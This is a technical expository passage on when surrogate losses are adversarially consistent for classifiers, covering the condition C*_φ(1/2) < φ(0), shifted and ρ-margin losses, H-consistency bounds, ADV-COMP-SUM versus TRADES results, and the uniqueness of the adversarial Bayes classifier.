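A learner that may use any measurable function gains nothing by randomizing, but it still has to choose a loss. For this learner there is an exact test of whether a loss works on every data distribution. If φ meets the usual assumptions, it is adversarially consistent for all distributions exactly when

C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier and colleagues showed that a loss must have this property to be consistent for every data distribution. A year later, Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the property is also sufficient.

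### Inputs with evenly split labels

When both labels are equally likely at an input, the conditional risk of a score α is the average of φ(α) and φ(−α). The condition requires this average to be strictly less than φ(0), its value at α = 0, for some α.

The choice of label doesn't matter at such an input, with or without an adversary. Under attack, however, the classifier has to give the same label throughout the ball around the input, or the conditional error rises from 1/2 to 1. A loss whose average is lowest at a score of zero pulls scores towards zero, the only value near which a tiny difference between neighbouring points can change the label.

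The ordinary criterion, which Frank stated as C*_φ(η) < φ(0) for every η ≠ 1/2, leaves out the case η = 1/2. The adversarial condition implies the ordinary one. For each fixed score, the conditional risk is linear in η, so C*_φ, the pointwise infimum of these lines, is concave. It is also symmetric about 1/2, so it is highest there. If C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), as the adversarial condition requires, then C*_φ is below φ(0) everywhere, and the loss is also consistent without an adversary.

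For a convex loss, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0), so no convex loss meets the condition. The unshifted sigmoid and ramp losses also fail, as they did for linear models, because this average equals φ(0) at every score α. The same is true of any loss of the form λ + ψ(α), where λ is a constant and ψ is odd (ψ(−α) = −ψ(α)).

### Close to the minimum and always wrong

Take the two-point example again, with positive examples at x = 1, negative examples at x = −1 and ε = 1, but now give each class a mass of 0.5. Let

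fₙ(x) = −1/n for x > 0 and fₙ(x) = +1/n for x < 0,

with either value at x = 0. Every positive example can reach a point with score −1/n, and every negative example can reach a point with score +1/n. The adversarial logistic risk is therefore log(1 + e^(1/n)), which is 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.698 for n = 100. It tends to ln 2 ≈ 0.693. No function can do better than that, because the adversary can move both classes to 0, where the labels are evenly split.

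So the sequence minimizes the surrogate risk, but its adversarial error is 1 for every n, while the optimum is 1/2. Each fₙ mislabels all the data even without an attack.

By contrast, the function gₙ, which is +1/n for x > 0 and −1/n elsewhere, classifies all the unaltered data correctly and has the optimal adversarial error of 1/2. Its adversarial logistic risk is only 1/(2n) lower than that of fₙ, so the two risks are nearly equal for large n. The jump at 0 does not cause this, since the continuous function −x/n also has an adversarial error of 1 and a logistic risk that tends to ln 2.

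The functions fₙ converge to f = 0, which minimizes both the logistic risk and the adversarial error. Its logistic risk is ln 2 under every attack, and its adversarial error is 1/2 because it labels every input −1. Anyone who checks only the limit will therefore miss the problem.

Exact minimizers are reliable well beyond this example. Suppose that φ is strictly decreasing and consistent without an adversary, like the logistic loss, and let f* minimize the adversarial surrogate risk exactly. By complementary slackness, an optimal attack moves almost every positive example to a point with the lowest score in its ball, and almost every negative example to a point with the highest. If any point in the ball gives an error, then so does the attacked point. On the attacked data, f* also minimizes the ordinary surrogate risk, and hence the ordinary error. So f* has the lowest possible adversarial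 error. For these losses, inconsistency can therefore come only from functions that are almost optimal but not exactly optimal.

### Densities do not help

Meunier and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary using a single input x with evenly split labels and functions equal to −1/n at x and 1/n everywhere else. Data concentrated on one or two points are a special case, and the problem might disappear when the classes have densities. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) stated in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* that, for distributions with densities, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also adversarially consistent. Their plan was to compare the minimizers of the two risks.

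Their later paper contradicts this claim. Let both classes be uniform on the same ball of radius R, and let ε = 2R, so that the adversary can move any example to any point of the ball. Let fₙ be 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. The worst-case loss of every example is then φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0). If C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), this limit is the minimum, but the adversarial error is again 1 instead of 1/2.

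The centre has probability zero, so fₙ performs exactly like the constant classifier −1 on unaltered data, and that classifier is optimal. But changing the label at the centre doubles the adversarial error.

Frank later called this counterexample atypical and showed that convex losses are consistent for many other distributions.

Consistency must also hold for every minimizing sequence, including those that no training algorithm would produce. In the two-point example, the adversarial logistic risk of f(x) = wx is ln(1 + e^(−2w)) for negative w and ln 2 for all other w. For negative w the slope is always steeper than 1, so gradient descent with a fixed step size raises w by at least that step each time. After finitely many steps w is no longer negative, the gradient is zero, and training stops at a classifier with the optimal error of 1/2. The logistic loss is inconsistent because a nearly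 minimal surrogate risk doesn't guarantee a nearly minimal error, but training with it can still end at an optimal classifier.

### Shifted losses

The sigmoid needs only a small repair. Meunier and colleagues proposed the shifted odd losses

φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ),

where ψ is odd, continuous, never increasing, and strictly decreasing near zero. The constant λ keeps the loss non-negative, and τ > 0 is the shift. The average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is now λ plus half of ψ(α − τ) − ψ(α + τ). At α = 0 this is greater than λ. As α grows, the two ψ terms approach the same limit and the average falls to λ. For the sigmoid shifted by 1, it is 0.731 at a score of zero, 0.690 at ±1, 0.611 at ±2 and 0.508 at ±5, and it tends to 0.5.

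Any positive shift is enough, even for the ramp loss. The ramp loss needed a narrower range of shifts for linear models because their scores are bounded, whereas unrestricted functions can always reach the region where the average is low.

Meunier and colleagues proved that these losses are adversarially calibrated. They first consider an input with η ≠ 1/2. The worst-case conditional risk over a ball is at least the conditional risk of each score in the ball, and both risks have the same minimum. So if a function nearly minimizes the worst-case risk, every score in the ball nearly minimizes the ordinary conditional risk and therefore has the right sign.

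Now suppose that η = 1/2 and that nearly optimal functions take both signs in the ball. Each score must approach a minimizer of the average of φ(α) and φ(−α), and zero is not a minimizer. So some scores approach a negative value α and others a positive value β. The adversary can force a loss of φ(α) on the positive label and φ(−β) on the negative label. The average of these two losses exceeds the minimum by at least half of φ(α) − φ(β), a fixed positive amount, so the functions were not nearly optimal. This step assumes that φ is strictly decreasing near zero, which excludes the ρ-margin loss because that loss is flat for negative scores.

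Calibration doesn't imply consistency under attack, and Meunier and colleagues could not prove consistency. They came fairly close for losses that fall from 1 to 0, such as the sigmoid with or without a shift. For these losses, the minimal adversarial surrogate risk equals the minimal adversarial error, and the same attacks are optimal for both. They also proved that any sequence that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk also minimizes the ordinary error on optimally attacked data.

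The two-point example shows how much that last result leaves open. The optimal attack moves everything to 0, where every function has an error of 1/2. The sequence fₙ therefore satisfies the result's conclusion, although a different attack can double its error. The proof also applies to the unshifted sigmoid, which is not consistent. Meunier and colleagues noted that they had not used the shift and correctly suspected that a proof of consistency would need it.

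They did completely settle the case in which some classifier has zero adversarial error. Every loss that is consistent without an adversary is then adversarially consistent for that distribution. Such a classifier can give arbitrarily large scores of the right sign throughout the balls, so the infimum of the surrogate risk is zero. The inequality R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f)/φ(0) therefore implies that the adversarial error tends to zero along any minimizing sequence. In the two-point example, this case arises when ε = 0.5. The logistic risk of fₙ still tends to 0.693, but the infimum is now zero, so fₙ is no longer a minimizing sequence.

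### Why the condition is sufficient

Frank and Niles-Weed turned the suspicion about the shift into a proof. The first step is about single scores. If C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), scores near zero are too expensive at every η, including values other than 1/2. To see this, write the conditional risk as

C_φ(η, α) = (η − 1/2)(φ(α) − φ(−α)) + ½(φ(α) + φ(−α)).

Let a be the smallest non-negative score that minimizes the second term. By assumption a > 0, though it may be infinite. The second term is larger strictly between −a and a than at either endpoint. For η > 1/2, the first term never increases with α, so over this range it is lowest at a. Therefore no score strictly between −a and a is optimal. The case η < 1/2 follows by symmetry.

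Since the conditional risk is continuous, there are then positive numbers c and δ, with φ(c) < φ(0), such that for every η, each score from −c to c has conditional risk at least δ above the minimum. For the ρ-margin loss, c = ρ/2 and δ = 1/4 work.

The second step uses the game. Fix an attack that is optimal for φ, and let fₙ be any sequence that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk. By the earlier decomposition of the excess surrogate risk, two things follow:

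- On the attacked data, the ordinary surrogate risk of fₙ tends to its minimum.
- The surrogate risk of fₙ under the fixed attack approaches its risk under the strongest attack on fₙ.

This is an approximate form of complementary slackness. The remaining step is to prove the same two statements with errors in place of surrogate losses. If both hold, the adversarial error of fₙ approaches the lowest error possible on the attacked data. This lowest error is at most the value of the zero-one game, which equals the minimal adversarial error by the minimax theorem.

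The first statement transfers easily. Because the loss is consistent without an adversary, a sequence that minimizes the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data also minimizes the ordinary error on that data.

The second is harder, and it is the one that fails for convex losses. In the two-point example with the logistic loss, the attack that moves every point to 0 nearly maximizes the loss of fₙ, because all the scores are close to zero, but it causes only half as many errors as the strongest attack could.

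The excess surrogate risk of scores near zero rules this out. Suppose the attack moves a positive example from x to x′, and some point in the ball around x has a score of zero or below. The worst-case loss in the ball is then at least φ(0). Because the fixed attack is nearly the strongest, the loss at x′ is almost as large and exceeds φ(c), except for a share of examples that tends to zero. So the score at x′ is at most c. Scores between −c and c have an excess surrogate risk of δ, and fₙ nearly minimizes the surrogate risk on the attacked data, so such scores become rare. The score at x′ is therefore below −c for almost all of these examples, and the fixed attack causes an error too.

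The same argument works for negative examples. The fixed attack therefore causes all but a vanishing share of the errors that any attack could cause, as the proof requires.

Frank and Niles-Weed add that the proof extends to other sets of perturbations, as long as the corresponding games have a value and optimal strategies.

### The losses compared

All the losses below are consistent in ordinary classification, but only the last two pass the adversarial test.

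| Loss | Best scores at η = 1/2 | C*_φ(1/2) | φ(0) | Adversarially consistent for all distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Exponential | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | any score | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | ±∞ | 0.5 | 0.731 | yes |
| ρ-margin | ρ or more, −ρ or less | 0.5 | 1 | yes |

The hinge loss is not consistent for every data distribution. When the labels are evenly split, consistency requires some score to have a strictly lower expected loss than a score of 0. Under the hinge loss, a score of 1 only ties with a score of 0, which still allows the bad sequence.

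For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also give a bound on the error, with a much shorter proof:

R^ε(f) − R^ε_* ≤ R^ε_φ(f) − R^ε_φ,*,

where the stars mark the minimal risks. The ρ-margin loss is never below the zero-one loss, so R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f). Its minimal conditional risk is min(η, 1 − η), the same as for the zero-one loss, so the adversary's two problems are identical and the two minimal risks are equal. Subtracting the common minimum gives the bound.

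An excess ρ-margin risk of 0.01 thus guarantees an excess adversarial error of at most 0.01, for any distribution and any ρ. In the two-point example, fₙ has a ρ-margin risk of 1 for every n, above the minimum of 0.5.

This proof doesn't cover the shifted sigmoid. With a shift of 1, the loss is 0.731 at zero, so it isn't always above the zero-one loss. Dividing it by 0.731 would fix that, but the two minimal risks would then differ. Frank and Niles-Weed left bounds for other losses open in 2023, and Frank supplied them two years later.

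### What a consistent loss costs

Any loss that is consistent for every data distribution is non-convex. This is a disadvantage for linear models, because with a convex loss their training problem is convex and an algorithm can find its global minimum. It matters less for neural networks, whose training problem isn't convex in the network's parameters even with a convex loss.

Flat regions may be the more serious difficulty. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every negative score, so an example whose score the adversary can push below zero contributes no gradient. If most examples are like this when training starts, the algorithm gets little information about how to improve. The shifted sigmoid is nearly flat at very negative scores. With a shift of 1, its slope at a score of −5 has magnitude 0.0025, compared with 0.993 for the logistic loss.

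The size of the shift involves a compromise:

| Shift of the sigmoid | φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2) | Magnitude of the slope at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.007 |

With a shift of 0.1 the loss is consistent, but in the two-point example the functions fₙ misclassify everything and still come within about 0.025 of the minimal surrogate risk. Training has to get closer to the minimum than that to rule them out. A shift of 5 excludes them by a wide margin but leaves almost no gradient near the decision boundary.

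The theorem requires only that, for some α > 0, the loss falls by more between 0 and α than it rises between 0 and −α, so flatness isn't necessary. For example, halving the hinge loss's slope for negative scores gives φ(α) = 1 − α/2 for α < 0 and max(0, 1 − α) otherwise. This loss is non-convex only because of the kink at zero. The average of φ(1) and φ(−1) is 0.75, which is less than φ(0) = 1, so by the theorem the loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution, even though its slope is −1/2 on every misclassified example.

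These guarantees assume that the learner can use any measurable function, and they fail for the linear functions with unit weights discussed earlier.

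## 2022–2025: Guarantees for restricted model classes and the losses built on them

The condition C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0) determines whether a surrogate loss is consistent when the learner can use any measurable function and can minimize the surrogate risk exactly. In practice, a learner uses a fixed network architecture and stops training with some excess risk. In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues gave conditions for consistency within a restricted class, but consistency describes only the limit, not how much error remains at a given surrogate risk. In 2022, Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong began to prove inequalities that bound this error for restricted classes. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), collects these and later results.

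### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

Let H be the class of functions the learner can use, and write R^ε_*(H) and R^ε_φ,*(H) for the lowest adversarial classification risk and the lowest adversarial surrogate risk in that class. An H-consistency bound is an inequality

R^ε(f) − R^ε_*(H) ≤ Γ(R^ε_φ(f) − R^ε_φ,*(H)) for every f in H,

where Γ is a non-decreasing function. If Γ(t) tends to 0 with t, the bound implies consistency within H, and it also gives a number for every f along the way.

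The proofs start at a single input, as those of Bartlett and colleagues did. They compare the conditional risk of f at x with the lowest conditional risk that any function in H achieves at x. If a concave Γ bounds the excess error by the excess surrogate loss at every input, Jensen's inequality extends the bound to the averages. The trouble is that different inputs may call for different functions, so perhaps no single function in H does as well as the average of these pointwise minima. The minimizability gap M(H) is the shortfall: the lowest risk in H minus the average of the lowest conditional risks. It is never negative. What the averaging proves is therefore

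R^ε(f) − R^ε_*(H) ≤ Γ(R^ε_φ(f) − R^ε_φ,*(H) + M_φ(H)) − M₀₁(H),

where M_φ and M₀₁ are the gaps of the adversarial surrogate and zero-one losses.

If H contains all measurable functions, both gaps are zero without an adversary but can be positive with one. In the two-point example with masses 0.7 and 0.3, each point has only one label, so the lowest conditional error is 0 at both points. The lowest adversarial error is 0.3, so the gap is 0.3. The worst-case ρ-margin loss has the same gap. Since Γ(t) = t for this loss over all measurable functions, the two gaps cancel, which leaves the bound that Frank and Niles-Weed proved.

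In a smaller class they need not cancel. The linear functions with unit weight vectors and no intercept again provide an example, with ε = 0.1 and all examples positive, 60% at (0.2, 0) and 40% at (−1, 0). Each point is robustly classified correctly by some unit vector, but no unit vector classifies both correctly, so the adversarial zero-one gap is 0.4. For the worst-case ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.5, no unit vector guarantees a score above 0.1 at (0.2, 0), so the loss there is at least 0.8. Misclassifying that point raises the loss from this minimum by only 0.2, to 1, so the bound needs the factor 1/0.2 = 5.

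| ρ | Lowest surrogate risk in the class | Average of the lowest conditional risks | Surrogate gap | Factor | Excess error allowed at the surrogate minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 5 | 5 × 0.12 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |

With ρ = 0.5, the surrogate minimum is at the wrong vector, whose error of 0.6 is exactly 0.2 above the best. The bound is correct and can't be improved here, but it doesn't rule out this failure. With ρ = 0.1, the surrogate selects the right vector even though the surrogate gap is larger, so a small surrogate gap is not by itself a good sign. The relevant quantity is the difference Γ(M_φ) − M₀₁.

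In practice, nobody knows either gap. Zhong describes the minimizability gap as an inherent property of the class and the distribution that one can't hope to estimate or minimize. More training data doesn't reduce it.

### Worst-case convex losses admit no useful bound

Guarantees are weaker for the losses that adversarial training normally uses, which are worst-case versions of convex, non-increasing losses. Suppose that H contains the zero function and that, around some input, one function in H is robustly positive and another is robustly negative. Zhong's thesis shows that, for these losses, any bound valid for all distributions must then have Γ(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t, so it allows an excess error of one half even when the surrogate loss is at its minimum.

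This follows from the same evenly split input as in the 2021 calibration results. If a score of zero counts as wrong on both labels, the zero function has an excess surrogate risk of 0 and an excess error of 1/2 on this input. So Γ(0) ≥ 1/2, and because Γ never decreases, Γ(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t ≥ 0. If a zero score counts as the label −1, sign-changing linear functions with tiny slopes still give Γ(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t > 0, which is equally uninformative.

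The theorem also covers losses for which φ(α) + φ(−α) is constant, such as the unshifted sigmoid. The 2021 negative results for worst-case losses applied only to convex losses.

Massart's noise condition, with |2η(x) − 1| ≥ ξ, changes the picture. Let H contain the linear functions w·x + b on the unit ball with bounded weights and |b| ≤ B. For the worst-case hinge loss, Zhong's bound becomes, in this notation,

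R^ε(f) − R^ε_*(H) ≤ (1 + ξ)/(2ξ) × [R^ε_φ(f) − R^ε_φ,*(H) + M_φ(H)] / min(B, 1).

The first factor is 1 when the labels have no noise, 5.5 when the majority label has probability at least 55%, and 50.5 when it has probability at least 50.5%. So a convex loss does have a decent bound on data whose labels are nearly certain, provided its gap is small. (The unshifted sigmoid has a similar one.)

### The bound for the ρ-margin loss

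The worst-case ρ-margin loss needs no noise condition. For the same linear class, the thesis gives

R^ε(f) − R^ε_*(H) ≤ ρ/min(B, ρ) × [R^ε_φ(f) − R^ε_φ,*(H) + M_φ(H)].

The intercept bound B matters because of inputs at the origin. A nonzero weight vector only lowers the worst score in the ball around the origin, so the largest worst-case score in the class is B, which a constant function achieves. If B < ρ, the loss on the favoured label can fall only from 1 to 1 − B/ρ.

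If the adversary can make a function wrong on either label, both labels have a worst-case loss of 1, so the function's surrogate risk is 1. The best constant function lowers this risk by max(η, 1 − η) × min(B, ρ)/ρ and the error by max(η, 1 − η). The ratio of these two reductions is the factor in the bound. A function that is robustly wrong gives the same ratio.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, ΛB replaces B, where Λ bounds the sum of the absolute output weights. When the surrogate gap is zero, the linear bound implies the consistency result of Awasthi and colleagues. The bound still holds when the gap is positive, but with the gap added.

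With B = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the factor is 10. Choosing ρ ≤ B reduces it to 1, but a very small ρ makes the loss almost the same as the zero-one loss, with a nonzero gradient only in a narrow strip of scores.

Zhong checked the tightness of these bounds in a simulation with 10 million samples, an attack radius of 0.1 and the function f(x) = −5x. Seven eighths of the data are negative examples, clustered where the adversary can only just cause them to be misclassified. As the cluster tightens, the error and the worst-case losses approach each other. This confirms the constant but is a weak test of the theory, because on these data the bound reduces to R^ε(f) ≤ R^ε_φ(f), which holds for any loss that is never below the zero-one loss.

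### Comp-sum losses

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, turned this line of work into a training method for networks with n classes. Such a network gives each class y a score f_y(x) and predicts the class with the highest one. A comp-sum loss applies an increasing function to a sum over the wrong classes:

Φ^τ( Σ exp(f_y′(x) − f_y(x)) ), with the sum over all y′ ≠ y,

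where Φ^τ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1 − τ), or log(1 + u) when τ = 1. Let p be the probability that the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, assigns to the true class. The sum equals 1/p − 1, so each loss is a simple function of p. Mao and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with several of them, without any attack:

| τ | Loss | Formula | Value at p = 0.1 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
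|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum-exponential | 1/p − 1 | 9 | 87.4% | 57.9% |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | −log p | 2.30 | 92.6% | 70.9% |
| 1.5 | Generalized cross-entropy | 2(1 − √p) | 1.37 | 92.0% | 69.9% |
| 2 | Mean absolute error | 1 − p | 0.9 | 90.4% | 9.0% |

The paper also proves bounds for ordinary classification. If the gaps are zero and the excess surrogate risk is t, the excess error is at most √(2t) for cross-entropy and nt for the mean absolute error, where n is the number of classes. At t = 0.005, the cross-entropy bound is 0.1. The mean absolute error has a tighter bound with ten classes (0.05) and a looser one with 100 (0.5).

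Mao and colleagues attribute the poor results of the mean absolute error to both the factor n and the difficulty of optimizing this loss. The second reason seems much more convincing for CIFAR-100, where an accuracy of only 9% suggests that training never got near a small t. An H-consistency bound applies to a given surrogate risk and doesn't help a learner reach it.

### From the ρ-margin version to a trainable loss

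For the adversarial setting, Mao and colleagues replace the exponential by the ρ-margin function φ_ρ and take the worst case over the ball:

ℓ_ρ = sup Φ^τ( Σ φ_ρ(f_y(x′) − f_y′(x′)) ), with the supremum over x′ within ε of x.

(The paper's main text reverses the score difference, but the appendix gives it correctly.) This loss has an H-consistency bound but inherits the flat regions of φ_ρ, so the paper derives an upper bound on it that is easier to optimize.

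Let Δ(x) be the vector of the n − 1 differences between the score of the true class and the scores of the others. The derivation has three steps:

- Φ^τ never rises faster than its argument, so moving from x to x′ raises the loss by at most the increase in the sum.
- Each φ_ρ changes at a rate of at most 1/ρ, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum rises by at most √(n − 1)/ρ times the Euclidean length of Δ(x′) − Δ(x).
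- Since φ_ρ(u) ≤ exp(−u/ρ), the part of the loss that remains at x is at most the ordinary comp-sum loss with all scores divided by ρ.

The result is the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss,

comp-sum loss of f/ρ at x + ν sup ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖, for any ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ.

The first term rewards correct classification of the unaltered input, and the second penalizes any change the adversary can cause in the score differences. Mao and colleagues train models by minimizing this loss with regularization, a method they call ADV-COMP-SUM.

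### What the theorem covers

The theorem bounds the excess adversarial error by a constant times the excess of ℓ_ρ plus its gap, minus the zero-one gap. It assumes that the class is symmetric and locally ρ-consistent. A class is symmetric if, at each input, it can choose the score of every label independently from the same set of functions. It is locally ρ-consistent if, for every input x, it contains a function that keeps the scores of any two labels at least ρ apart and ranks the labels in the same order throughout the ball around x.

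Constant scores spaced ρ apart (0, ρ, 2ρ and so on) satisfy the second condition, so a hypothesis class with intercepts between −B and B satisfies it for n labels whenever (n − 1)ρ ≤ 2B. With ten labels and ρ = 1, B must be at least 4.5. Linear models with large enough intercepts and most neural networks in use satisfy the condition for some ρ.

Mao and colleagues, and later Zhong, print the constant in the bound as Φ^τ(1), but it should be 1/Φ^τ(1). Take two classes and a single input whose label is certain. A function that misclassifies this input has an excess error of 1 and can have an excess surrogate loss of Φ^τ(1), which is log 2 for τ = 1. The printed bound would then limit the excess error to (log 2)² ≈ 0.48, while the corrected bound gives exactly 1. The argument in the appendix works with the corrected constant, so only the constant in the theorem changes, to about 1.44 for τ =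 1.

In the two-point example, the gap under attack is positive even when the class contains all measurable functions, so Mao and colleagues' statement that the gaps are zero in most common cases is too optimistic in the adversarial setting. The zero-one gap is zero if some function in the class has zero adversarial error, but it is unknown whether any network of a given size comes close to that on photographs.

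More seriously, the guarantee is weaker for the loss that the algorithm minimizes than for ℓ_ρ. In the corollary for the smooth loss, the right-hand side is the smooth loss's risk minus the minimum risk of ℓ_ρ, which is smaller than the smooth loss's own minimum. So the right-hand side need not approach zero even if training minimizes the smooth loss perfectly.

Evenly split labels at a single input again show how much this can matter. With two classes and τ ≤ 1, the smooth loss is convex in the scores, and its lowest risk is Φ^τ(1), when the two scores are equal. The lowest risk for ℓ_ρ is half of that. The corollary (with the corrected constant) therefore allows an excess error of

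(Φ^τ(1) − ½Φ^τ(1)) / Φ^τ(1) = 1/2.

The smooth loss fails for sign-changing functions with tiny slopes, just as the convex losses it was meant to improve on do, so the problem is not just a loose bound.

### The comparison with TRADES

The benchmark in the experiments was TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its loss is

cross-entropy at x + β max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the prediction at x′ departs from the prediction at x. The weight β trades accuracy on unaltered inputs against stability under attack. The smooth comp-sum loss has the same structure, with a Euclidean distance between score differences in place of the divergence between probabilities.

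Mao and colleagues followed the training set-up of a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, whose TRADES results they reproduced. They used wide residual networks of three sizes (WRN-28-10, WRN-34-20 and WRN-70-16, where the first number is the depth and the second the width), 400 passes over the data, and ten steps of projected gradient descent for each training attack. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, without extra or generated images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. They tested each network with 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and with AutoAttack, and averaged over three runs. Each cell gives TRADES first and ADV-COMP-SUM second:

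| Data and network | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% / 84.50% | 55.92% / 57.28% | 55.19% / 55.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% / 85.59% | 57.54% / 58.92% | 56.70% / 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% / 86.16% | 57.90% / 59.35% | 57.05% / 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% / 63.10% | 31.39% / 33.76% | 29.93% / 31.05% |
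| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% / 93.98% | 61.01% / 62.97% | 57.84% / 58.13% |

These 2023 results come from a restricted training protocol, so they are useful for comparing the two losses but not for judging what robust training can achieve today. The comparison is fairly careful. The new loss does better in every cell, and it improves robustness without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

The gains under AutoAttack are about half those under PGD on both CIFAR datasets, and on SVHN the gain falls from 1.96 points to 0.29. Part of the improvement measured under PGD is therefore resistance specific to that attack. The 0.29-point gain on SVHN is also not much larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.19 and 0.12 points.

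### Does consistency explain the gains?

The corollary doesn't apply to any of the networks in the table. Its derivation requires ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ, but Mao and colleagues set ρ = ν = 1 throughout. With ρ = 1, ν would have to be at least 3 for ten classes and about 9.9 for a hundred. At ν = 1, the derivation doesn't guarantee that the trained loss is an upper bound on ℓ_ρ.

The choice of comp-sum loss doesn't seem to matter much either. The CIFAR-10 results use τ = 0.4, but Mao and colleagues report similar results for other common values, including τ = 1. With τ = 1 and ρ = 1, the first term is ordinary cross-entropy, as in TRADES. The remaining explanation for the difference is the second term, which penalizes changes in scores instead of probabilities, and the weight on that penalty.

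A direct test would be to train the same network on ℓ_ρ, the loss to which the theorem applies, and on the smooth loss with ν large enough for the derivation to hold. The paper reports neither experiment. It also doesn't vary the penalty while holding everything else fixed. The penalty may well be a better regularizer than the one in TRADES, and the theory did lead Mao and colleagues to try it, but this doesn't show that the guarantee is the reason it works.

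## 2024–2025: When convex losses are consistent after all

No convex loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution, but the counterexamples use unusual data, either two equal point masses exactly 2ε apart or two classes with the same uniform distribution on a ball. In both cases, the adversary can make the labels evenly split everywhere. Frank determined exactly which distributions cause this failure when the data has a density.

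The theorem concerns losses that are consistent without an adversary and satisfy C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), such as the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. If the data distribution has a density, such a loss is adversarially consistent for it exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. (The printed theorem omits ordinary consistency, but both halves of the proof assume it. The kinked loss of Bartlett and colleagues shows why: if the positive label has probability 0.6 everywhere, "always positive" is the only sensible answer, and the kinked loss can still settle on "always negative".)

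Uniqueness depends on the data and on ε but not on the loss. For a given distribution with a density, the hinge, logistic, exponential and unshifted sigmoid losses are therefore either all consistent or all inconsistent.

### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

In ordinary classification, two classifiers count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. This is too crude under attack, where changing the label of one point can affect every example within ε of it. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proposed a replacement. If a classifier is represented by the set of inputs it labels +1, two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy when every set between their intersection and their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. Any labeling of the points where the two disagree then leaves the adversarial error unchanged.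 The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if any two are equivalent in this sense.

Here is a harmless disagreement. Negative examples have density 1/5 on [−1/4, 1/4], positive examples have density 3/5 on the rest of [−1, 1], and ε = 1/8. Labelling everything positive is optimal, with an adversarial error of 0.1, the total mass of the negative examples. But one can also relabel any part of [−1/8, 1/8] as negative. No positive example can reach that interval, and almost every negative example can still reach a positive point outside it, so the adversarial error stays at 0.1. (The ordinary error does change. It falls from 0.1 to 0.05 if the whole interval becomes negative. Frank's formula for this difference gives 0.2, more than the total mass of the negative class.)

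Suppose that "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, each with an error of 1/2. A classifier with alternating positive and negative stripes narrower than ε lies between them. The adversary can move every example into a stripe with the wrong label, so the striped classifier has an error of 1. The two constant classifiers are therefore not equivalent, and uniqueness fails.

Uniqueness is simpler to test when the data has a density. It holds exactly when all adversarial Bayes classifiers misclassify the same mass of positive examples under attack. They then misclassify the same mass of negative examples too, because their total errors are equal. The two constant classifiers fail this test by the largest possible margin, since one misclassifies every positive example and the other misclassifies only the negative ones.

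### The condition on the attacked data

The adversary's side of the game gives another equivalent condition. Let P* be the attacked data under an optimal attack, and η* the probability of the positive label there. For data with a density, uniqueness holds exactly when some optimal attack satisfies

P*(η* = 1/2) = 0.

The condition has to be about *some* attack rather than every attack, because an adversary can create unnecessary ties. In the two-point example with masses 0.7 and 0.3, moving everything to 0 gives η* = 0.7 there. Moving all the negative mass but only 0.3 of the 0.7 positive mass to 0 gives η* = 1/2. Both attacks maximize the number of errors, but the second creates a tie that the first avoids.

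### Why uniqueness is enough

The proof starts with an attack that is optimal for φ and leaves no mass at η* = 1/2. For small enough r, only a small share of the attacked data then has η* within r of 1/2. For the rest, Frank shows that a loss that is consistent without an adversary penalizes weak scores. For each r there are positive numbers c and k such that, whenever |η − 1/2| ≥ r, a score that doesn't reach c on the side of the more likely label has a conditional risk at least k above the minimum. Losses that are adversarially consistent for every distribution penalize scores near zero even at η = 1/2. For convex losses, k shrinks to zero as r does, so the proof can use this bound only away from η = 1/2.

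Let fₙ be a sequence that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk. As in the proof for losses that are consistent for every distribution, the fixed attack gives scores below c to nearly all the positive examples that an adversary could move to a score of zero or below. But scores below c are rare where the positive label is clearly more likely. So in the limit, the adversary can cause errors on no more positive mass than the fixed attack places where η* ≤ 1/2. By the same argument, the errors on negative examples are at most the negative mass where η* ≥ 1/2.

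The sum of these two limits is the lowest possible adversarial error, except that it counts any mass at η* = 1/2 under both labels. Frank needs only the case without ties, but the argument also bounds the damage when ties exist:

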